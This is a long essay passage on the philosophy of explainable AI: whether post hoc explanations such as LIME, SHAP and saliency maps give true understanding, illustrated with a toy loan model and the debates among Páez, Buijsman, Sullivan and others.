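They then argue that an explanation remains an explanation however complicated it becomes. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from twenty laws that together imply that law. Complexity therefore makes a network harder to understand but no less explainable. In their view, people must be able to explain something to understand it, though being able to explain it is not enough. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that someone finds easier to understand, for example by restricting it to a smaller range of cases.

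Páez replies that the claim of Erasmus and colleagues is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, every output has one, whether or not anyone knows it. If an explanation is a true account that someone can state, he thinks the outputs of a deep network have none.

His objection to the statistical account is convincing. The philosopher Carl Hempel devised it to explain individual events, but Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain a network's accuracy. If they used it to explain why a network recognised a particular cat, their explanation would be only that a reliable cat detector will probably recognise a cat.

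Páez's objections to the deductive account are less convincing. He objects that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a trained network is a long list of particular facts about its weights. But the weights determine an output for every possible input, and earlier in the same chapter Páez says that this makes a model more like a law of nature than a single fact. He also argues that nobody can verify the weights, since many different settings would perform equally well. That is a problem for outsiders who see only the outputs, but the developers can look up the weights in the model's file.

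He argues against the two causal accounts, saying that a network's nodes exchange numbers, not physical signals, so any talk of causes is an analogy. The electronics are physical, but describing what happened in the circuits would not help anyone follow the calculation.

Much of this dispute is about the word "explanation". Both sides agree that a list of weights does not help people understand the system, and both recommend something simpler. But they disagree about whether people can understand something without being able to explain it. Páez thinks a mechanical model of the solar system can help someone understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, even if she cannot put the reason into words. He also thinks a simplified model of a network can give understanding without being strictly true, but that is a separate dispute.

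### Success as the test

Páez would stop trying to define "explanation" in AI and ask instead whether people can use a system successfully. They might predict its outputs, say what would reverse a decision, repair the system, profit from it or even game it. Researchers can observe all of these without guessing what anyone is thinking, so they can compare explanation methods by how well people perform afterwards. In an experiment Páez cites, van der Waa and colleagues asked participants to identify the factor that had decided a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations.

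Success at one task is weak evidence of general understanding, though. An applicant with a high income who has heard that guarantors always help can get a loan from the toy model without knowing that income matters. Someone who is allowed to run the model can answer any question about different inputs by trying them, and someone who has memorised its eight outputs can predict every decision. A good test would prevent people from looking up the answers, use cases they have not seen, and include questions about the model's workings as well as its outputs. For a model as small as the toy one, only questions about its workings would distinguish the auditor from the loan officer who has memorised its outputs.

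### Explaining a calculation without causes

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, agrees that models are not causal systems but thinks people can still explain a model's outputs. He argues that a model is an abstract mathematical object. The same model can run on many computers, and if a faulty chip makes one of them give a wrong answer, the fault is in that computer, not the model.

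On this view, a model's inputs do not cause its output, just as 2 and 3 do not cause their sum, 5. An explanation can still describe how the output depends on the inputs, since different inputs could have given a different output. A model depends on its training data in a similar way. Face-recognition systems used to be far less accurate for people with darker skin, and researchers traced the gap to training sets that consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. The explanation is that the gap would have been smaller if the sets had included more dark-skinned faces. People can check such claims by running or retraining the model on a physical computer.

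The ability account of understanding is compatible with this change. If its "causal patterns" become patterns of dependence, Ana can still use the pattern about guarantors in the same way. Buijsman is also more optimistic than Páez about changing inputs, which he says helps people work out what function a model computes and predict its outputs in new situations.

Without causes, however, it is harder to say why explanations run in one direction. Everyone the toy model approves has a high income, so a person can infer the income from the approval, but the approval does not explain the income. Some philosophers reply that several different inputs could usually have produced the same output. A refusal by the toy model, for instance, could come from any of five combinations. Buijsman does not think this is enough, because some methods find the closest input that would give a chosen output, and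 so lead from an output to one definite input. He appeals instead to the order in which a program runs, since on any computer the input has to be there before the calculation can produce the output. His answer therefore relies on causes again, but only as a feature of the computers that run the model.

Some explanations do not depend on any order of steps. Suppose a bank wants its model to treat two groups equally in three respects. It should approve the same share of each group, the same share of those who would repay, and the same share of those who would not. In group A, 80 per cent of applicants would repay, and in group B, 50 per cent. If the model approves 90 per cent of good borrowers and 20 per cent of bad ones in both groups, its approval rates are

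A: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

B: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The gap of 0.21 equals (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.5). It disappears only if both groups repay at the same rate or the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make the model useless. This arithmetic is why the bank cannot meet all three requirements, so an auditor will not find the reason in the weights or the training data. Buijsman calls this explanation by constraint, an idea he takes from the philosopher Marc Lange. The explanation applies to every model that tells good borrowers from bad ones, as long as the two groups repay at different rates.

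## Must an explanation be true to give understanding?

Everything Ana learned by experimenting with the toy loan model was true of it. With a real black box, the explanation people receive often comes from a surrogate model, which works differently from the original and sometimes gives different outputs. Páez thinks a surrogate can still help people understand the original. Critics of post hoc explanation think it mostly gives people a feeling of understanding rather than understanding itself. Much of this argument has been about LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that showed students that a wolf classifier was relying on snow.

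### How LIME produces an explanation

LIME explains one output at a time. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs no access to a black box's workings, only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. The procedure in *Why Should I Trust You?* has five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person would recognise and that can be switched off, such as the words in an email or the patches of a photograph. The black box itself may use quite different features.
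2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off parts at random.
3. Submit each copy to the black box and record the output.
4. Give each copy an importance, which shrinks the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, with the more important copies counting for more, and report the weight it gives to each part.

Step 5 is to find the linear model *g* that minimizes the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))². Here *f*(*z*) is the black box's output for copy *z*, and π(*z*) is the copy's importance, exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original. The person running LIME chooses σ, which sets how quickly importance falls as *D* grows, and also limits how many parts can have a nonzero weight, so that the reader gets a short list.

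The toy model approves anyone with a high income and either a clean record or a guarantor. Ben has all three, so it approves him. With three features there are only eight possible copies, so LIME can use each one once. In this example, a copy's importance halves for every feature switched off, which is one setting of the formula above. An output of 1 means approval.

| Features left on | Toy model | Importance | Linear model |
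|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Income, clean record | 1 | 1/2 | 0.81 |
| Income, guarantor | 1 | 1/2 | 0.81 |
| Clean record, guarantor | 0 | 1/2 | 0.15 |
| Income | 0 | 1/4 | 0.59 |
| Clean record | 0 | 1/4 | −0.07 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 1/4 | −0.07 |
| None | 0 | 1/8 | −0.30 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at −0.30 and adds 0.89 for a high income, 0.22 for a clean record and 0.22 for a guarantor. Ben's explanation would be a bar chart with one long bar and two short ones. If a score above 0.5 counts as approval, the linear model agrees with the toy model in seven of the eight cases. They disagree only on Ana's case (a high income, a past default and no guarantor), which the linear model would approve.

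The mistake arises because the linear model adds the same amount for a guarantor regardless of the applicant's other features. In the toy model, a guarantor makes no difference to Ben while his record is clean, but decides the outcome for Ana. The weights also depend on σ. If importance falls off so fast that only copies with one change count, the weights approach 1, 0 and 0. If all eight copies count equally, they are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. The reported influence of a guarantor can therefore range from 0 to 0.25 for the same toy model and applicant.

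Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. Switching off patches of a photograph cannot explain a model that labels every sepia picture "retro", because the colour is not confined to any particular patch. And if the black box is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They note that LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the altered copies of the input and show the user the result.

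### The charge of rationalization

Rudin objects that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong." She argues that an explanation completely faithful to what the black box computes would be the same as the black box, and nobody would then need the black box. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations."

*Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar complaint about medicine, where a substantial proportion of the AI devices that US regulators have cleared are black boxes. In an interpretable model, the function that explains an output is the one that produced it. The reasons that a post hoc method supplies need not be the actual reasons or have any causal connection with them, as when a person rationalizes his own behaviour. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding",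 because it gives users the false impression that they understand the black box better than before.

Rudin's argument proves less than her slogan suggests, because it applies only to explanations that are supposed to reproduce all of a black box's outputs. "Ana would have got the loan if she had had a guarantor" can be perfectly true, and the bank would still need its model to assess the next applicant. This is a counterfactual explanation, which reports what change would have reversed a decision. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that supporters of counterfactual methods argue that such statements cannot be false, because they come from the black box's own outputs. The statements leave out most of the truth, but that does not make them false.

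LIME's linear model does get something wrong, so for surrogates the objection still has to be answered. The philosophical account that treats understanding as an ability comes with a careful reconstruction of it, which has three premises:

1. The explanation consists of a model that works differently from the black box.
2. That model has imperfect fidelity to the black box.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

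It follows that post hoc explanations of this kind probably do not provide a significant degree of understanding. This conclusion is milder than Babic and colleagues' charge, since it allows that the explanations may provide a little real understanding. The first two premises are plainly true of LIME, which adds up weights where the toy model applies a rule, and which gives the wrong answer about Ana, so the argument depends on the third premise.

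### How false can an explanation be?

Philosophers of science have traditionally accepted factivity, the requirement that an explanation be true. According to Páez, their reason is that without this requirement, we seem forced to admit that chemists had a genuine explanation of burning when they attributed it to the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Many philosophers also hold that understanding why something happened requires a true explanation. Páez discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. However coherent his story is, he does not understand why the house burned down.

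Strict factivists hold that everything a person's understanding rests on must be true. Moderate factivists require only the central claims to be true and tolerate errors in peripheral ones. Catherine Elgin rejects both versions of the requirement. Science is full of what she calls "felicitous falsehoods", such as frictionless planes and perfectly rational buyers, and she does not regard them as defects that better science will remove. In her view, a model can be "true enough" because it is approximately true, false only in irrelevant respects, or false only about cases nobody cares about. Whether it is true enough depends on what people use it for.

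Páez sides with Elgin and offers a counterexample to Pritchard. An engineer uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. That physics is strictly false, since relativity has replaced it, but nobody would say that this prevents her from understanding the collapse. He concludes that the truth requirement is plausible only in simple cases like the fire, and highly doubtful wherever people have to use idealizations and models.

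But the two cases differ in more than complexity. The man with the burnt house is wrong about what made the difference, while the engineer is wrong about effects that are too small, at the speed of a sagging bridge, to have altered what happened. Moderate factivists can accept both verdicts, because the engineer's central claim, that the load was greater than the beams could bear, is true. Even a strict factivist can reply that the engineer understands the true claim that Newton's physics gives the forces to within a tiny error.

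An engineer who uses Newton's equations also doesn't have to believe the false part. She can know that relativity is more accurate, and would switch to it if she were designing navigation satellites. The man who blames vandals, however, believes that vandals were responsible. A refused applicant who reads that her income was decisive will likewise believe it, unless someone tells her that the statement is a simplification.

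### A gas that does not exist

The standard example of a useful falsehood is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*. It relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas, where a mole is a fixed number of particles and *R* is a constant. Physicists can derive it by assuming that the particles take up no room and do not attract or repel one another. No such gas exists, but the law helps people understand why a balloon swells as it rises into thinner air.

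To see how much harm the assumption does, physicists can put the interactions back in. They then get the virial equation,

*PV*/*nRT* = 1 + *B*/*v* + *C*/*v*² + …

where *v* is the volume per mole, and *B*, *C* and so on depend on the temperature and on how the particles interact. The ideal gas law sets all of these corrections to zero. For carbon dioxide at 77 °C, a standard approximation gives a *B* of about −0.082 litres per mole and a *C* of about 0.0018 (in litres squared per mole squared). At close to normal air pressure, a mole takes up about 25 litres. The first correction is then −0.003 and the second is 0.000003, so the ideal law is wrong by about a third of one per cent. If someone squeezes the same gas into a quarter of a litre, the corrections grow to −0.33 and 0.03, and the law puts the pressure about 40 per cent too high.

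The same false assumption is harmless in a thin gas and serious in a dense one. The philosopher of science Michael Strevens explains the difference with an idea that Sullivan calls minimalist idealization. In his view, a good explanation contains only difference-makers, the factors without which the result would not follow, and a scientist may distort anything else. In a thin gas, the interactions make practically no difference to the relation between pressure and volume. By setting them to zero, a scientist saves effort and also communicates that they do not matter. Physicists therefore keep the law even where they could easily use a more accurate one.

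Sullivan contrasts the ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between gas particles, with a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computing time, the modellers let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The limit was dropped because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to motorways. Mathematically, it may have been no cruder than ignoring the forces between gas particles. But people were using the model to decide who was responsible for the pollution, which depends heavily on how far each source's nitrogen travels.

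Angela Potochnik permits more distortion than Strevens does. One of her examples is a model of how vampire bats could have evolved to feed neighbours that have failed to find a meal. In the model, bats meet repeatedly in pairs and do better in the long run if they help those that help them. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction do affect how real animals evolve, so these assumptions misrepresent genuine difference-makers. Biologists make them to bring out one pattern, the long-term benefit of returning favours, that would otherwise be lost among others. Potochnik considers this legitimate as long as that pattern is the one people are asking about.

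### Are surrogates like the gas law?

On the ability account, these examples show that the third premise is false. The ideal gas law has both of the defects that the objection attributes to surrogates, since it works differently from a real gas and makes imperfect predictions, but it plainly gives people a good deal of understanding. According to this account, a surrogate is an idealized model of another model, and LIME's distortions have the same three benefits as the distortions in scientists' models. They make the explanation simple enough to follow. They show what does not matter by giving it a weight of zero or greying it out in a photograph. They also direct attention to the pattern the user needs, since an applicant is more likely to be able to make a small change to her circumstances than a large one.

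This refutes the third premise as a general claim, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate is more like the gas law than like the nitrogen model. The three benefits don't settle that question either. A false model can easily be simple, as is conceded in the defence, where simplicity counts as evidence only for a model already known to predict well.

Whether a simplification counts as flagged depends on the reader. A physicist who sees the interactions set to zero knows that they are not zero and understands that they can be neglected here. If Ben sees a zero beside "guarantor", he will probably conclude that guarantors make no difference to the bank's model, and he may tell Ana not to bother finding one.

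The third benefit is the most convincing, because LIME's answers about Ben are correct as long as only one thing changes. Its linear model correctly predicts that he would lose the loan if his income fell, and that he would keep it if he lost his guarantor or if a default appeared on his record. Someone who knows that the explanation covers only single changes has learned something true about the loan model, even though the loan model does not add up weights.

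A sceptic may still ask how anyone can know that a surrogate has picked out a real pattern in a black box that nobody understands. The defence's reply is that scientists are in much the same position, since they know about the evolution of bats or the warming of the climate through models, which they judge by their predictions and other virtues. Users of surrogates are better off in one respect, because they can check any single case against the black box itself. Even on this defence, existing methods often disagree with one another, and people can design models to fool them. Its claim is only that nothing rules out success in principle, so whether a method succeeds has to be tested.

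Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that post hoc explanations can improve doctors' functional understanding of a black-box system, without claiming that the explanations reproduce its exact reasoning. They also expect the explanations to make teams of doctors and AI systems more accurate, and to help doctors justify decisions based on a system's advice.

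A rough explanation could well do the first two, but the last is harder to reconcile with falsehood. If a doctor tells a patient that the system put her low on a list because of her kidney function, and her kidney function played no part, he has given her a false reason. The ability account, though otherwise very tolerant of idealization, agrees on this point. An applicant who is told that she was refused a loan because of her low income has received a proper justification only if her income is what drove the decision.

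### Is the truth about a network out of reach?

Another reason Páez gives up the requirement of truth is that people cannot meet it in machine learning. He says it is "in principle" impossible to give a true causal explanation of a black box's decision. Developers introduce randomness when they select data and train a network. The finished function may involve millions of values that depend on one another. He says that examining all the weights will not let anyone understand a specific decision, and that nobody can trace the network's failures to particular paths through its layers.

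The randomness is mostly irrelevant. It affects which network the developers end up with, but after training the weights stay fixed, and an ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input. Some systems, such as those that generate text, also make random choices while they run, but a computer can record those too.

The number of values in a network can be an obstacle to understanding it, but not to giving a true account of it. The toy model can be written as a network of two units. The first unit outputs 1 if the applicant has a clean record or a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. The second adds that number to 1 for a high income or 0 for a low one, and approves the loan if the total is 2. For Ana, the first unit outputs 0, the total is 1, and the network refuses her. That sentence is a complete and true account of the computation. The same kind of account for a network with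 a billion weights would be vastly longer. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can have a computer write out every multiplication and addition that led to a given output, and each line will be true. But nobody could take in such an account, as Räz observes of a model's full history.

Páez could answer that a printout of a billion sums is not what he means by a causal explanation, and that such an explanation has to pick out the causes that matter and describe them in terms people can use. That is a fair requirement, but it changes the claim. There may be no true explanation short enough to grasp, and whether there is one depends on the network and the question. The network that learned to output the absolute value of a number can be summed up in a line, however many weights it has. For a network that reads X-rays, nobody has a summary that is both short and exact.

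Short, true explanations are much easier to find for single decisions than for a whole model. Even if an enormous network replaced the toy model, running it once more would show whether a guarantor would have changed the answer for Ana, though it would not tell her much about anyone else. People are tempted to idealize when they want an explanation that is short and also covers many cases, because such an explanation usually can't be fully accurate as well. So the impossibility Páez describes is a poor reason to abandon truth altogether, although he is right that a short explanation of the whole model will often have to distort it.

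### Separating idealization from deception

If some falsehoods are harmless and others mislead, researchers need a way to tell which kind a given method produces. Sullivan proposes a framework for this called SIDEs ("Separating Idealization from Deceptive Explanations"), which divides the assessment into five parts.

| Part | What researchers ask | For a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the explanation for? | To show her why the model refused her, or to tell her how to get a loan |
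| Practice | What kind of idealization is this, and what justifies it? | Distorting only what made no difference to the refusal |
| Ideals | What should it achieve? | A simple explanation that isolates the difference-makers |
| Rules | What test would show that it has succeeded? | Removing the supposedly irrelevant factors and checking that the refusal stands |
| User-facing explanation | Does the reader know its purpose and limits? | A letter that states which changes it covers |

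An idealization fails if any of these parts does not meet its standard, or if the parts do not fit together. Problems can begin with the purpose. Sullivan points out that Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to establish trust. But patients often trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, while in other settings people will trust a decision only if they know the reasoning behind it. A simplification that is fine for the first kind of trust could be useless for the second.

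For the middle parts, Sullivan adopts the working hypothesis that explanation methods are meant to produce minimalist idealizations, since researchers have hardly begun to say what kind of idealization they practise. She then suggests three rules for testing whether a method succeeds. Below, *b* is the black box and *e* is the model that explains it.

- Map: *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every input *x*. The two models always give the same output.
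- Elimination: *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*), where *X* is the full set of features in a case and *Y* is any selection from those that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing them leaves the decision unchanged.
- Prob: the probability that one of the other rules holds for an input is greater than some threshold *t*.

Sullivan's reservation about map is that it ignores which features the explanation names. This is a serious weakness when *x* ranges only over recorded cases, because the surrogate that predicts re-arrest from race might pass. If *x* ranges over every possible combination of inputs, though, such a surrogate has to fail, because changing only a person's race would sometimes alter its output but never the black box's. In practice nobody can run all the combinations, so tests of map usually cover only a sample.

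Elimination does look at the features, one decision at a time. Suppose the bank limits LIME to a single feature and sends Ben the result: "Approved because income was high." This explanation treats his clean record and his guarantor as irrelevant. Elimination tests that by removing them, which here means replacing each with its unfavourable opposite. The toy model still approves Ben if either one is removed, but refuses him if both are. The explanation therefore fails, because a high income alone does not lead to approval.

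A tester who removed one feature at a time would have missed the fault in Ben's case. That would be a natural shortcut, since removing 20 supposedly irrelevant features one by one takes 20 trials, while there are more than a million ways to remove some of them together. Removing all of them at once would catch the fault in a single trial, but this test could miss faults in models where the effect of losing one feature cancels the effect of losing another.

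Two other short explanations pass. "Because income was high and the record was clean" still holds if the guarantor is removed, and "because income was high and there was a guarantor" still holds after a default. Each is enough for approval, neither can be shortened, and elimination gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If the bank sends only the first, Ben may wrongly think he needs to keep his record clean.

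In one sense, the failed explanation was right. If a difference-maker is something whose absence alone would have changed the decision, then Ben's income is the only one. Sullivan says that researchers must settle what they mean by difference-making before they can choose a rule, and even with three inputs, whether an explanation passes depends on that choice. Researchers also have to decide what it means to remove an input. A low income is an obvious opposite of a high one, but it is not clear what removing an applicant's age would mean, or whether a grey patch in a photograph counts as the absence of a cat's ear.

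The last rule, prob, relaxes either of the others. Someone looking for faults in a model may accept an explanation that is probably right, because a false lead wastes only a little time. But an applicant who has been refused wants to know the actual reason rather than the most likely one.

### How often do the leading methods fail?

Sullivan concludes that failure is widespread, both for methods like LIME and for counterfactual ones. Her evidence on map comes from a comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often scored lower. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination. The closest is work by Slack and colleagues, who built models whose LIME explanations hid the most important feature, and did the same for SHAP, another feature attribution method. This suggests neither method reliably satisfies elimination.

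The figure for map is weaker evidence against LIME than it looks, because LIME does not try to match a black box everywhere. Its linear model for Ben is right about every applicant who differs from him in one feature, and a fair version of the rule would require agreement only within a stated neighbourhood. The work on hidden features is stronger evidence, since those explanations were wrong about the case they were meant to explain. But it used models deliberately designed to deceive, so it does not show how often the methods go wrong on ordinary models. Sullivan presents her findings as a qualitative analysis and claims only that the methods are likely to distort more than the irrelevant features.

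Counterfactual methods fail for a different reason. They also idealize, because they must select a few of the many changes that would have reversed a decision, and the right selection depends on the purpose. If the purpose is recourse, which means telling people how to get a different result, the method should report only changes they can make. Suppose a bank's model refused an applicant mainly because of her race. Good advice on recourse would have to leave out her race and might tell her to pay off a credit card. That advice could be sound, but if the bank presents it as the reason for the refusal, the bank conceals the discrimination.

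Recourse also requires a causal account of the world, because changing one of an applicant's circumstances usually changes others. Sullivan reports that most work on recourse is not meant to provide one.

Sullivan considers two remedies. The first is to use several surrogates together instead of expecting one to do everything. Chemists do this with two theories of bonding that make incompatible assumptions. A combination would also be harder to fool, since Slack and colleagues found that models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although models designed to fool SHAP did affect LIME. But nobody has a good rule for combining explanations that conflict, and several at once can confuse the people who receive them. Sullivan thinks this remedy may suit engineers who are checking a model better than members of the public.

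The other option is to accept that explanation methods may be doing something new. Idealization in science usually ignores the details of particular cases to reach a general pattern, whereas LIME distorts the general behaviour of a black box to describe one case. Sullivan wonders whether this might be a separate practice of "hasty generalization", with its own standards. Researchers would then have to explain why those standards are good ones, because naming a method's faults does not make the method legitimate.

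Whatever the remedy, the reader has to know what the explanation distorts. Räz regards this as a minimal requirement, but he warns that labels marking the distortions tend to disappear as other people take up an idealized explanation, until they present it as a description of how the system actually works. Labels can also undo the simplification. If the bank tells an applicant everything that its simplified explanation gets wrong, it gives her back the complexity it was trying to spare her. Räz thinks an expert could take each person through the differences between the simplified explanation and the full one, but that would be expensive.

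A good label can be short. "Approved because income was high" misled Ben about what would happen if he lost both his clean record and his guarantor. The bank could instead write, "If only one of these three things changed, only a lower income would cost you the loan." This label is true and comes from the same run of LIME.

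## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

The bank can be sure its label for Ben is true, because the toy loan model has only eight possible inputs and anyone can read its rule. For a real black box, there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with, so researchers have to work out what else would happen if an explanation were faithful, and check whether it does.

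### Why approval is not a test

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the easiest check, which is to ask people whether an explanation makes sense, measures only plausibility, not faithfulness. People who don't already understand the model can't recognise a faithful explanation. They can only compare the explanation with how a sensible person would have decided, and the model may have decided differently. For example, if a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful explanation would cite the snow, which looks wrong to people who expect it to cite the animal.

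For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject testing an explanation by comparing it with reasons people wrote in advance. Developers can train a program to write explanations by showing it human examples. The program learns to sound like a person justifying the decision, but nothing in that training ties its text to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such a text next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes the text for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

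Researchers also cannot measure faithfulness by whether explanations help people do their jobs. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answer. This complicates Páez's proposal to judge explanations by what people can do afterwards. These users can tell when to rely on the model, but they could not predict how it would respond to a different text.

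Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that are supposed to be inherently interpretable. Some researchers had treated attention weights, which set how much each word counts inside a language network, as a built-in explanation. Later experiments cast doubt on whether these weights reflect why the network produces its outputs.

Tests that avoid human judgement need some other assumption about what faithful explanations look like. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature, and the toy model violates all three.

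| Assumption | A test based on it | Where the toy model breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Two models give the same outputs if and only if they reason in the same way | Check that a method explains two such models identically | A program that checks income first and one that checks it last approve the same people |
| A model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasons are similar | Change the input slightly and check that the explanation barely changes | The model refuses both Ana and a similar applicant with a low income, but a guarantor would help only Ana |
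| Each part of the input contributes independently | Delete the parts that an explanation ranks lowest and check that the output stays the same | Ben can lose his clean record or his guarantor, but not both |

A faithful explanation can therefore fail any of these tests. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that an explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so a determined critic will always find a case where it is wrong. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful or not.

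### One approval, three correct answers

Testing the numbers in a feature attribution first requires a definition of an input's "contribution" to an output, and the toy model shows how much the choice of definition matters. The model approves Ben, who has a high income, a clean record and a guarantor. Its output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and removing a feature again means replacing it with its unfavourable opposite.

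One method removes each feature from Ben's case in turn and scores it by how far the output falls. Removing the high income lowers the output from 1 to 0, so income scores 1. Removing either the clean record or the guarantor leaves the output at 1, because Ben needs only one of them, so both score 0.

Another method starts with an applicant who has none of the three features and adds one at a time. The model rejects an applicant with only a high income, only a clean record or only a guarantor, so all three features score 0.

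Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over every order in which someone could add the features. Each time, the feature that turns the refusal into an approval gets the credit. There are six orders:

- If income comes first and the clean record second, the clean record gets the credit.
- If income comes first and the guarantor second, the guarantor gets it.
- In the other four orders, at least one of the other two features is already there when income arrives, so income gets it.

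Income therefore scores 4/6, or 2/3, and each of the others scores 1/6. In general, the Shapley value of feature *i* is the sum, over every set *S* of the other features, of

|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *n* is the number of features, |*S*| is the size of the set and *v* is the model's output when only those features are present. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

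| Method | Income | Clean record | Guarantor | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 1 | 0 | 0 | Which single loss would cost Ben the loan? |
| Add one | 0 | 0 | 0 | Which feature is enough alone? |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | How much does each feature add on average, over all orders? |

All nine numbers are correct, so methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. It would be a mistake, though, to use the 0 for the guarantor in the top row to answer a different question, such as whether the bank's model ever considers guarantors.

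A single method can also give different numbers, depending on what replaces a missing feature. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, typically uses values from other cases. If each missing feature is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, an applicant with no features fixed has a 3/8 chance of approval, and Ben's scores become 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. These add up to 5/8, the difference between his certain approval and the 3/8 chance.

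### What happens when methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They paid little attention to the exact numbers, which nearly all thought were not comparable. They worried when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the outcome.

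The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the areas being scored. LIME and a version of SHAP scored whole regions of each picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.001 for two other methods, which scored single pixels.

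Some of this disagreement probably has the same cause as the differences in Ben's scores. Suppose a model adds two points for every year an applicant has spent in her job, and one applicant started hers today. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as an input changes, gives her job tenure a score of 2. Another method multiplies the gradient by the input and gives 0. Both scores are right, because another year would add two points and her tenure has added none yet. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed closely with a smoothed version of itself, and gradient times input agreed closely with a related method called Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, as one would expect if the two pairs measure different things.

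But Krishna and colleagues also found that explanation methods tended to disagree more as models became more complex, and they suspect that the methods may be going wrong in different ways. They had no correct explanations to compare with, so the study can't show whether the methods disagree because of errors or because they answer different questions.

Practitioners also could not tell which of two conflicting explanations was true of the model. In a follow-up study, 25 researchers and data scientists looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. They often chose a method for its theory or publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 who had seen explanations conflict in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and only two suggested measuring fidelity. Relying on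 a favourite method is not safe either, because some methods can be manipulated to produce misleading explanations.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Practitioners would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that comparing some methods may be meaningless, because their designers started from different ideas of what an explanation is. That seems too pessimistic, because once we know which question each of Ben's scores was meant to answer, anyone can check the score by running the model.

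### Does the explanation change when the model does?

An explanation that stays the same whatever the model has learned cannot explain what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into two tests for the heat maps that people use to explain image networks.

One test replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new heat map with the original. The other shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a new network on them. This network memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. A faithful heat map should look quite different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels. The networks tested ranged from small ones that read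 handwritten digits to a large one that recognised objects in photographs.

Randomizing the model's weights changed the heat maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM, as it should, but hardly changed those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. Its maps lost any correlation with the originals almost at once when the comparison distinguished pixels that counted for the answer from those that counted against it, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in them.

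Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed methods to an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any network. An outline of a bird looks like a good reason for answering "bird", so a viewer who judges by plausibility will accept it whether or not the network used it.

The tests can only rule methods out. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass both without explaining anything. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heat maps changed when the weights did, and takes this to suggest that they show what the model really sees. But the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

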